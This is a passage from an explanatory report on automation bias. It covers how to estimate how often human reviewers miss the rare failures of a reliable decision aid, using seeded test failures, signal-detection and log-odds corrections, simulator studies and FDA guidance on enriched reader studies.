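For example, if α and β are both 1.5, an average of 35% becomes 64%, while an average of 5% stays at about 5%. The first image's label changes from "normal" to "blast" and the second's stays "normal", so this adjustment can prevent misses without adding many false alarms.

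The table gives the results on the work images when 20% of the known images showed blasts.

| Who judged, and how | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually only | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

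Recalibrating each person separately made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues suggest that this method overcorrects when targets are rare and is unstable when each person has seen few known images. The method may also be working as intended. If only a fifth of cells are blasts, someone who can't distinguish them well should seldom put the probability above 50%, for the same reason that the best criterion for overriding a reliable aid is so strict. Nine people together have more information than any one of them, but averaging their cautious answers gives another cautious answer. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second adjustment corrected these underestimates.

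Recalibration improves the final labels but doesn't make anyone more observant. It also works only if people's judgements contain some evidence. If none of an aid's users opened the source data, their answers would reflect only how reliable they think the aid is, and no α or β could identify which of the aid's answers were wrong. Few workplaces can afford nine reviewers per case.

Epping and colleagues recommend using two sets of known cases, one with extra targets for feedback and one with the same prevalence as the real work for measuring performance. This is sensible, but the extra targets in the first set would still lead people to expect more targets in the second.

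### How seeding changes the measured rate

Suppose an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, and an employer adds nine test cases with deliberate aid failures to every 1,000 real cases. Staff then encounter ten failures in 1,009 cases, so the failure rate they see rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

Suppose also that the staff would miss 60% of failures at the lower prevalence but only 30% at the higher one. The employer will measure a conditional error rate of 30%, which is correct for an office with seeding. About three real failures in every 10,000 real cases will get past both the aid and the staff there, compared with about six in an otherwise identical office without seeding. Applying the 30% to the office without seeding would underestimate its joint error rate by half.

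A large employer can reduce this distortion by testing each person only once. If 100 reviewers each handle 50 cases a day, they will handle 100,000 cases in 20 working days. Seeding one failure per reviewer among those cases would give 100 responses, enough to estimate the conditional error rate to within about ten percentage points. No reviewer would have seen an earlier seeded failure, so the measured rate should be close to the rate without seeding, as long as the reviewers don't expect a test or warn one another.

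Testing each person once can't identify the weak reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed roughly 100 projections per screener before comparisons between individuals reached the minimum reliability that psychologists usually accept, and more when most screeners scored above 90%. Even with nine seeded failures per 1,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need about 220 working days to encounter 100 seeded failures.

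### Permanent seeding

If the employer never stops seeding, the 30% in the example is the right rate to use, because real failures will always occur among seeded ones. This applies to airports that are legally required to use TIP. The seeded failures must be of the same kinds as the real ones and equally difficult, and staff must not be able to tell the two apart. The employer must also withdraw each seeded failure before anyone acts on it, as TIP does by removing the projected weapon from the image.

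Feedback can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. Similarly, a reviewer who questions an aid's answer and learns that it wasn't a test might conclude that the answer was right. Frequent covert tests reduce this risk at airports because screeners learn from them that an alarm without a projection may still be a threat.

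The nine extra cases per 1,000 take up less than 1% of the staff's time, but needless overrides could do much more harm. Suppose seeding raises the share of correct answers that staff override from 2% to 4%, and lowers the conditional error rate from 60% to 30%. Per 1,000 real cases, that adds about 20 needless overrides and prevents only 0.3 uncaught failures. Seeding is then worthwhile only if an uncaught failure is at least 67 times as harmful as a needless override. This is easy to believe for a bomb on an aircraft, but much less so for a mistake in an expense claim.

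## Methods for correcting laboratory error rates

Before an aid is in service, a risk analyst can't measure its conditional error rate by seeding failures into ordinary use. The analyst has to start from laboratory data and decide whether to adjust them for rarer failures. Several methods exist for making this adjustment, and their results can differ widely. In Skitka's first study, the aid failed to announce 6% of events, and students missed 41% of those. For an aid that fails to announce 0.1% of events, one common method raises the 41% to between 46% and 88%, depending on which experiment supplies the adjustment.

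Researchers can seldom use real accidents to determine which figure is right. In *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues reviewed 17 attempts to model pilot error and found no true quantitative validation for any. They attribute this partly to aviation errors being too rare to provide a stable rate for testing a model.

### Reweighting by type and difficulty

An experiment's aid failures are rarely the same mix as the failures in real use. Reweighting keeps the laboratory error rate for each class of failure and changes only how much each class counts:

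field conditional error rate = sum over all classes of (class's share of the aid's field failures × laboratory error rate for that class)

The classes can be levels of difficulty. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. All the patients in the example have cancer, so every failure is a miss.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
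|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Missed by the software | 7% | 41% |
| Missed by the reader when the software missed them | 18% | 90% |
| Missed by the reader when the software marked them | 14% | 40% |

They calculate that readers would miss 23.5% of all cancers in the trial and 18.9% in the field. The same figures give an illustrative conditional error rate, the share of cancers missed by the software that the reader also misses. In the trial, the software misses 13.8 of every 100 cancers, and the reader misses 8.4 of those, or 61%. In the field, the software misses 10.4, and the reader misses 4.8 of those, or 46%. The correction lowers the error rates because the trial contained too many difficult cancers.

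Reweighting is valid only if the error rate within each class stays the same when failures become rarer. Strigini and colleagues warn that the rate may change, because readers could behave differently after a large change in the frequency of cancers or software failures. The method therefore corrects for which failures occur, but not for the effect of their frequency on readers' behavior.

Weighting error rates by type of failure can give a badly wrong estimate. The students in Skitka's experiment followed 65% of wrong directives and missed 41% of unannounced events. They faced six of each, so they erred on 53% of the aid's failures overall. In the earlier example of an aid that screens 1,000 cases, 99 of the 100 failures were false alarms, so weighting the students' two rates 99 to 1 would give a conditional error rate of about 65%. That is implausibly high, because 92% of that aid's alerts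 were wrong and hardly anyone would keep following two thirds of them.

Tumours in the same class can also differ in how difficult they are to detect. Suppose that half of the tumours in a class are clear and half are faint. The software and the reader each miss 10% of the clear ones and 50% of the faint ones, and the software has no influence on the reader. The reader will still miss 43% of the tumours that the software missed, compared with 24% of those it marked, because most of the software's misses are faint. If developers then cut the software's misses on faint tumours to 10%, the reader's error rate on tumours the software misses will fall to 30%, although the reader still misses the same share of clear and faint tumours as before.

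Cases are easier to sort by difficulty when people also judge them without the aid. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They used regression to estimate how the support affected decisions, because common assessment methods can miss cases where the support makes decisions worse.

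### Shifting the criterion

Signal detection theory offers a correction for rarity itself. It assumes that people can tell wrong answers from correct ones equally well in both settings, but demand more evidence before overriding an aid that seldom fails. The odds against failure are (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the failure prevalence. The correction has two steps:

new *c* = old *c* + *k* × ln(field odds against failure ÷ laboratory odds against failure) ÷ *d′*

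new conditional error rate = Φ(new *c* − *d′*/2)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. *k* is the fraction of the ideal shift that people make. The losses from each kind of mistake cancel out of the formula if they are the same in both settings.

Suppose an aid fails in 20% of laboratory cases, and people accept 30% of its wrong answers and override 10% of its correct ones. Their *d′* is about 1.81 and their *c* about 0.38. In the field the aid fails in 0.1% of cases, so the odds against failure rise from 4 to 999, or about 250-fold. The natural logarithm of 250 is 5.52, and dividing it by *d′* gives an ideal shift in *c* of 3.06. People who make a third of that shift have a *c* of about 1.40 and accept 69% of wrong answers. The table gives illustrative results for other failure rates.

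| Failure prevalence | Wrong answers accepted, no shift | One third of the ideal shift | Full ideal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (laboratory) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 30% | 41% | 63% |
| 1% | 30% | 53% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 69% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured for rare aid failures. Drivers in the road-hazard task made about 60% of the ideal shift. In this illustration, that percentage would mean people accept about 90% of the aid's wrong answers when it fails 0.1% of the time.

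Caruso and colleagues provide some support for keeping *d′* fixed. They combined 62 comparisons between low and medium target prevalence from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while the average change in sensitivity was 0.13 and not significant. However, they estimate that the change in sensitivity in a new study could plausibly range from −0.66 to 0.92. The 1.80 also can't replace *k* in the formula, because it is measured against the variation between people in each study.

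Their analysis also raises a problem with extending the formula to very low rates. Across the studies, the criterion shift grew roughly in line with the difference in prevalence in percentage points. If that pattern continued, a drop from 1% to 0.1%, which is less than one point, would hardly change the criterion. The formula uses odds, so it treats that drop as nearly three quarters as large as a drop from 20% to 1%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, so the studies can't show which pattern holds at the very low rates, where the correction matters most.

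Another weak point is that the usual *d′* formula assumes equal variation. In the illustration, people who make a third of the ideal shift override about 1.1% of correct answers, down from 10%. For that drop, the usual formula predicts that they would accept about 69% of wrong answers, while *d*ₐ, the alternative measure from baggage screening, predicts about 53%.

Once an aid is in service, its users' override rate can help narrow the range. If the aid fails in only 0.1% of cases, almost every override is needless, so an employer can estimate the needless-override rate without knowing which answers were wrong. A rate still near 10% would suggest no shift, and a rate near 1% would suggest a shift about a third of the ideal size. But people who check only 11% of cases, and judge those as they did in the laboratory, would also override about 1.1% of correct answers, while accepting about 92%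 of wrong ones. To distinguish these explanations, the employer would also need records of how often users check the aid's answers.

### Fitting a line to log odds

An analyst can avoid assumptions about criteria and checking by fitting a line to miss rates from experiments that varied prevalence:

ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *m* is the miss rate, *p* is the prevalence, and *a* and *b* are the line's intercept and slope. Using log odds keeps the predicted miss rate below 100%, however rare the failures become.

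Three points for the line come from the 2005 search for tools in luggage. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, gives the miss rates as 7% at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. The best-fitting slope is about −0.38, so the odds of a miss multiply by about 2.4 for every tenfold drop in the odds of a target.

To correct Skitka's omission rate, the analyst keeps this slope but starts from an omission rate of 41% at 6% failure prevalence. The log odds of a failure are −2.75 at 6% and −6.91 at 0.1%, a drop of 4.16. Multiplying this drop by 0.38 gives a rise of 1.57 in the log odds of a miss, from −0.36 to 1.21, or an illustrative omission rate of about 77%.

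The corrected rate is imprecise because the line is fitted to only three miss rates. The line passes within a percentage point of each, but the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.69 to −0.07, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 48% to 92%.

A larger problem is that the slope comes from people who searched luggage without an aid. The table applies different slopes from other experiments to the same 41%.

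| Source of the slope | Slope | Illustrative omission rate at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Road hazards, no feedback | −0.05 | 46% |
| Tools among photographs, corrections allowed | −0.25 | 66% |
| Road hazards with feedback, 50% and 4% prevalence | −0.34 | 74% |
| Tools in luggage | −0.38 | 77% |
| Four alarm systems of different reliability | −0.56 | 88% |

The alarm study by Onnasch and colleagues most closely matches Skitka's task, since the students in it also did other work while supervising an aid. It gives the steepest slope, but the differences between its alarms were not statistically significant. The choice of slope also depends on how much feedback users will get. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when people received feedback after every trial, and warn that laboratories giving such feedback may overestimate the effect in workplaces that don't. If users will rarely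 find out whether the aid was right, a shallow slope may be more appropriate.

Data from the phone game with rare prohibited items can test whether the luggage line holds below 1% prevalence. Players missed 8% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. If the miss rate is 8% at 1% prevalence, the luggage slope predicts a rate of about 17% at 0.1%. Players missed 73% of the items that appeared in less than 0.15% of bags. Those items may have been harder to recognize, but the gap is much too large to justify using the luggage line below 1%.

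### First-failure multipliers

Another approach multiplies the error rate of people who have already seen failures by the ratio of first-failure to later-failure error rates. In the 25 flight-simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues combined, the miss rate was 48% for first failures and 29% for later ones, a ratio of about 1.7. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the corresponding commission error rates were 20.4% and 4.5%, a ratio of about 4.5.

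Multiplying error rates can produce impossible results, since multiplying Skitka's 41% by 4.5 gives 185%. Multiplying the odds of an error avoids this. The odds ratios are about 2.3 for the pilots and 5.4 for the spacecraft students. Skitka's 41% already includes the first of the six failures that each student in that study faced. Allowing for that, the illustrative omission rate at a first failure is about 58% with the pilots' ratio and 74% with the spacecraft students' ratio.

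Neither ratio holds generally. The pilots' ratio was 2.2 for events outside the window and 1.0 for events on the instrument panel, so an error rate for missed gauge readings may need no correction. The spacecraft ratio is based on only 11 errors, and those were commission errors, whereas Skitka's 41% is for omissions.

The multiplier also does not depend on how rare failures are in the field. It is the same for an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases as for one that fails once in a million, although a user of the second has probably seen a much longer run of successes.

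### Simulator crews who expect a fault

Human reliability analysts have a similar problem with nuclear power plants. Serious accidents are rare, so analysts collect data from crews in training simulators, but these crews know that something is likely to go wrong. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission programme on simulators called for both a review of operating experience and experiments to measure operators' error rates under controlled conditions.

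Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, call the extra alertness of simulator crews hypervigilance. Operators expect a challenge when they are being tested but have no reason to expect one on a normal day at the plant. The paper cites a study of simulated anaesthesia in which the anaesthetist anticipated trouble in at least 64% of the scenarios and paid too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70%. To reduce this hypervigilance, the researchers gave the anaesthetist a junior colleague to supervise. Shirley and Smidts suggest that a routine maintenance procedure could similarly occupy a control-room crew before an accident begins.

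A simulator can also make people careless, because a mistake there harms nobody. Shirley and Smidts call this cavalier behaviour, and note that rewarding good performance can overcorrect and make people hypervigilant again. Crews may also follow procedures more strictly than usual because an evaluator is watching. A single multiplier for being in a simulator would therefore combine effects that raise the error rate with effects that lower it.

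According to Shirley and Smidts, researchers widely acknowledge these biases but have not addressed them systematically. SACADA, the NRC's system for collecting data from training simulators, doesn't account for them. Shirley and Smidts tested a way of measuring them with 30 student operators in 41 simulator sessions. They varied how familiar the accidents were and whether the session counted as an exam, surveyed the students afterwards, and recorded how long crews took to recognize and diagnose each accident. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of the effect of these conditions worked through the students' expectations and motivation.

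This was a demonstration of the method, so its estimates are not corrections for professional crews. The survey also can't show how much more the students expected an accident than a crew on an ordinary shift would, which is the expectation that matters most for rare failures. Students rated the likelihood of three named types of accident and "other", and an unbiased answer was 25% for each. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for the possibility that nothing will go wrong, so the answers can show only whether students expected the right accident.

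### Limits on the joint error rate

If rarer failures don't make people more careful, the field conditional error rate lies between the laboratory rate and 100%. This gives limits on the joint error rate without any assumption about criteria, slopes or first failures:

failure prevalence × laboratory rate ≤ joint error rate ≤ failure prevalence

The largest possible correction factor is one divided by the laboratory rate, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Skitka's 65% commission error rate could rise at most 1.5-fold, while the 4.5% rate among students who had already seen the spacecraft aid fail could rise about 22-fold. An analyst who starts from a high laboratory rate can often skip the correction and assume that people will catch none of the aid's failures.

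The table compares illustrative estimates for an aid that fails to announce one event in 1,000, all based on Skitka's 41%.

| Method | Conditional error rate | Joint errors per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rate without correction | 41% | 41 |
| First-failure odds ratio from pilots | 58% | 58 |
| First-failure odds ratio from the spacecraft | 74% | 74 |
| Log-odds slope from luggage | 77% | 77 |
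| Upper limit | 100% | 100 |

In the laboratory, where the aid failed to announce 6% of events, students made 2,440 joint errors per 100,000 events. The more reliable aid would therefore reduce joint errors at least 24-fold, even if its users missed every failure. The estimates in the table differ by at most a factor of 2.4. If engineers know the aid's failure rate only to within a factor of three, measuring that rate more precisely would reduce the uncertainty more than choosing a better correction for its users.

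Such a large drop is not guaranteed when the laboratory rate is low. Joint errors are certain to fall only if failures become rarer by a factor greater than the largest possible correction, which is about 22 for a laboratory rate of 4.5%. For example, if failures drop from 10% of cases to 1% and the conditional error rate rises from 4.5% to 60%, joint errors rise from 45 to 60 in 10,000 cases. Such a steep rise in the conditional error rate is most plausible when people stop checking altogether because failures have dropped below the break-even point.

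The limits are much less useful for deciding whether a human reviewer is worth the cost. With a laboratory rate of 41%, the reviewer would catch somewhere between none and 59% of the aid's failures in the field, so the safeguard could be anything from useless to fairly good.

### Reasons not to correct upwards

Several experiments, including the 1992 gauge-monitoring experiment, the 88-student spacecraft experiment and the AI-adviser experiments without feedback, found no significant effect of failure frequency or of a longer run of successes. An analyst could reasonably argue that the laboratory rate should be left uncorrected until someone shows such an effect under conditions like those of the real job.

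However, most of these experiments were too small to rule out a substantial effect, and none compared failure rates of 1% and 0.1%. They are stronger evidence against automatically applying a large correction than for applying no correction.

Low stakes in the laboratory are also a reason to be cautious about correcting error rates upward. A student loses little by accepting a wrong answer, while a pilot or doctor may be much more careful when lives are at risk. The laboratory rate could therefore already be too high, and an upward correction would increase the overestimate. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues suggests that high stakes don't always offset the effect of rarity, since radiologists missed a larger share of the same cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. But those radiologists were professionals in both settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much more careful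 a doctor is than a student.

The programmed failure rate may also be the wrong starting point. The students in Skitka's experiment thought the aid failed to announce about 19% of events, when the true figure was 6%. If their behaviour depended on the failure rate they expected, the log-odds correction should start from 19%, and a field user who correctly expected a 0.1% failure rate would have an illustrative omission rate of about 84% instead of 77%. But field users may overestimate failures too. If they expected a 5% failure rate, correcting from 19% to 5% would give an omission rate of only about 55%.

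Users may not notice a small change in an aid that is already very reliable. Strigini and colleagues make this argument about cancer-detection software, which misses few cancers in a population where cancer is rare. Its users may see too few misses to notice when an improved version misses even fewer. This is a good reason to use the same conditional rate for two versions of a reliable aid, but a much weaker reason to apply a rate measured in a laboratory where the aid failed every few minutes.

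### Enriched reader studies

Medical regulators face the same problem when companies test software on image collections with extra cancers, known as enriched collections. Wolfe puts the real frequency at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, lists research sets of chest X-rays in which about 18%, 39% and 70% of the images were positive.

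Enrichment can be hard to avoid. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, only ten of 4,813 chest X-rays showed a wrongly placed breathing tube. The researchers put all ten into a set of 377 for two radiologists to read, because abnormal positions were too rare in the full collection for meaningful comparisons.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives manufacturers non-binding advice on testing this software. The FDA accepts enriched studies in place of field tests, which may need too many patients when a disease is rare. It also accepts "stress tests" that contain harder cases than usual. The FDA warns that enrichment "will likely alter reader performance" and advises manufacturers to weigh the amount of enrichment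 against the bias it introduces.

FDA recommends comparing readers who use the software with a control group or session, usually without the software, using cases from the same population for both. If enrichment changes both results in the same way, the comparison can still show whether the software helps. This reasoning is sound for many purposes, but automation bias may affect only aided readers, who can be tempted to rely on the absence of a mark instead of searching the image.

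Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers and never marks a healthy image. If half of the images in a study show cancer, about one unmarked image in 11 will contain a missed cancer, so readers have good reason to keep searching. If four in 1,000 show cancer, as in screening, only about one unmarked image in 2,500 will. Readers who search unmarked images carefully in the study might not do so in the clinic, in which case the study would overestimate the software's benefit.

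FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. The area under the curve stays the same if the only change is that readers become stricter, so it could hide a growing reluctance to report cancers the software missed. This makes FDA's advice to calculate sensitivity and specificity from explicit decisions, such as whether to recall a patient, important for measuring automation bias.

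FDA also advises against choosing extra cases based on how the software performed on them. Adding cases the software got wrong would misrepresent its accuracy, and adding cases it got right would overstate it. Seeding failures goes against this advice. It is still a legitimate way to estimate the conditional error rate if the added failures resemble real ones, but the same data can't also show how much the aid improves decisions overall.

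Some researchers tell readers about the enrichment. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the set contained 129 malignant and 129 benign cases, and the researchers told readers that the proportions were about equal to reduce distortion of their decision thresholds. This probably makes readers' expectations more accurate for the study, but 50% is still far from the prevalence they would expect in screening. The main advantage for a later correction is that the analyst knows roughly what prevalence the readers expected.

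### Reporting checklist

An analyst can choose between these corrections only if the original experimenters report enough detail. For an experiment on automation bias, a useful report would give:

- **Failure prevalence for each type of failure.** State whether the denominator is all cases, all events or only the cases with a target, and give the target prevalence and the number of failures per hour.
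- **The order of failures.** Report errors at each person's first failure separately from later ones, and include any failures during practice.
- **Counts for each participant.** An average of 41% could mean that everyone missed some failures or that a few people missed nearly all of them, and confidence intervals should allow for this.
- **Responses to correct answers.** Without the rate of needless overrides, nobody can calculate a criterion or tell caution from good judgement.
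- **Checking behaviour.** Record which evidence people opened and for how long, separately from what they decided.
- **How the experimenters chose the failures.** Give the error rate of unaided people on the same cases, so that others can reweight the results by difficulty.
- **What participants expected.** Quote what they heard about the aid's reliability, describe the feedback they received, and ask them to estimate how often each type of failure occurred.
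- **The stakes and the effort.** Describe any rewards or penalties, the other tasks people had to do, and the time a check took.
- **Any correction for field use.** Give the uncorrected rate, the assumed field prevalence and the formula, and show how the result changes with other plausible slopes, shifts or multipliers.
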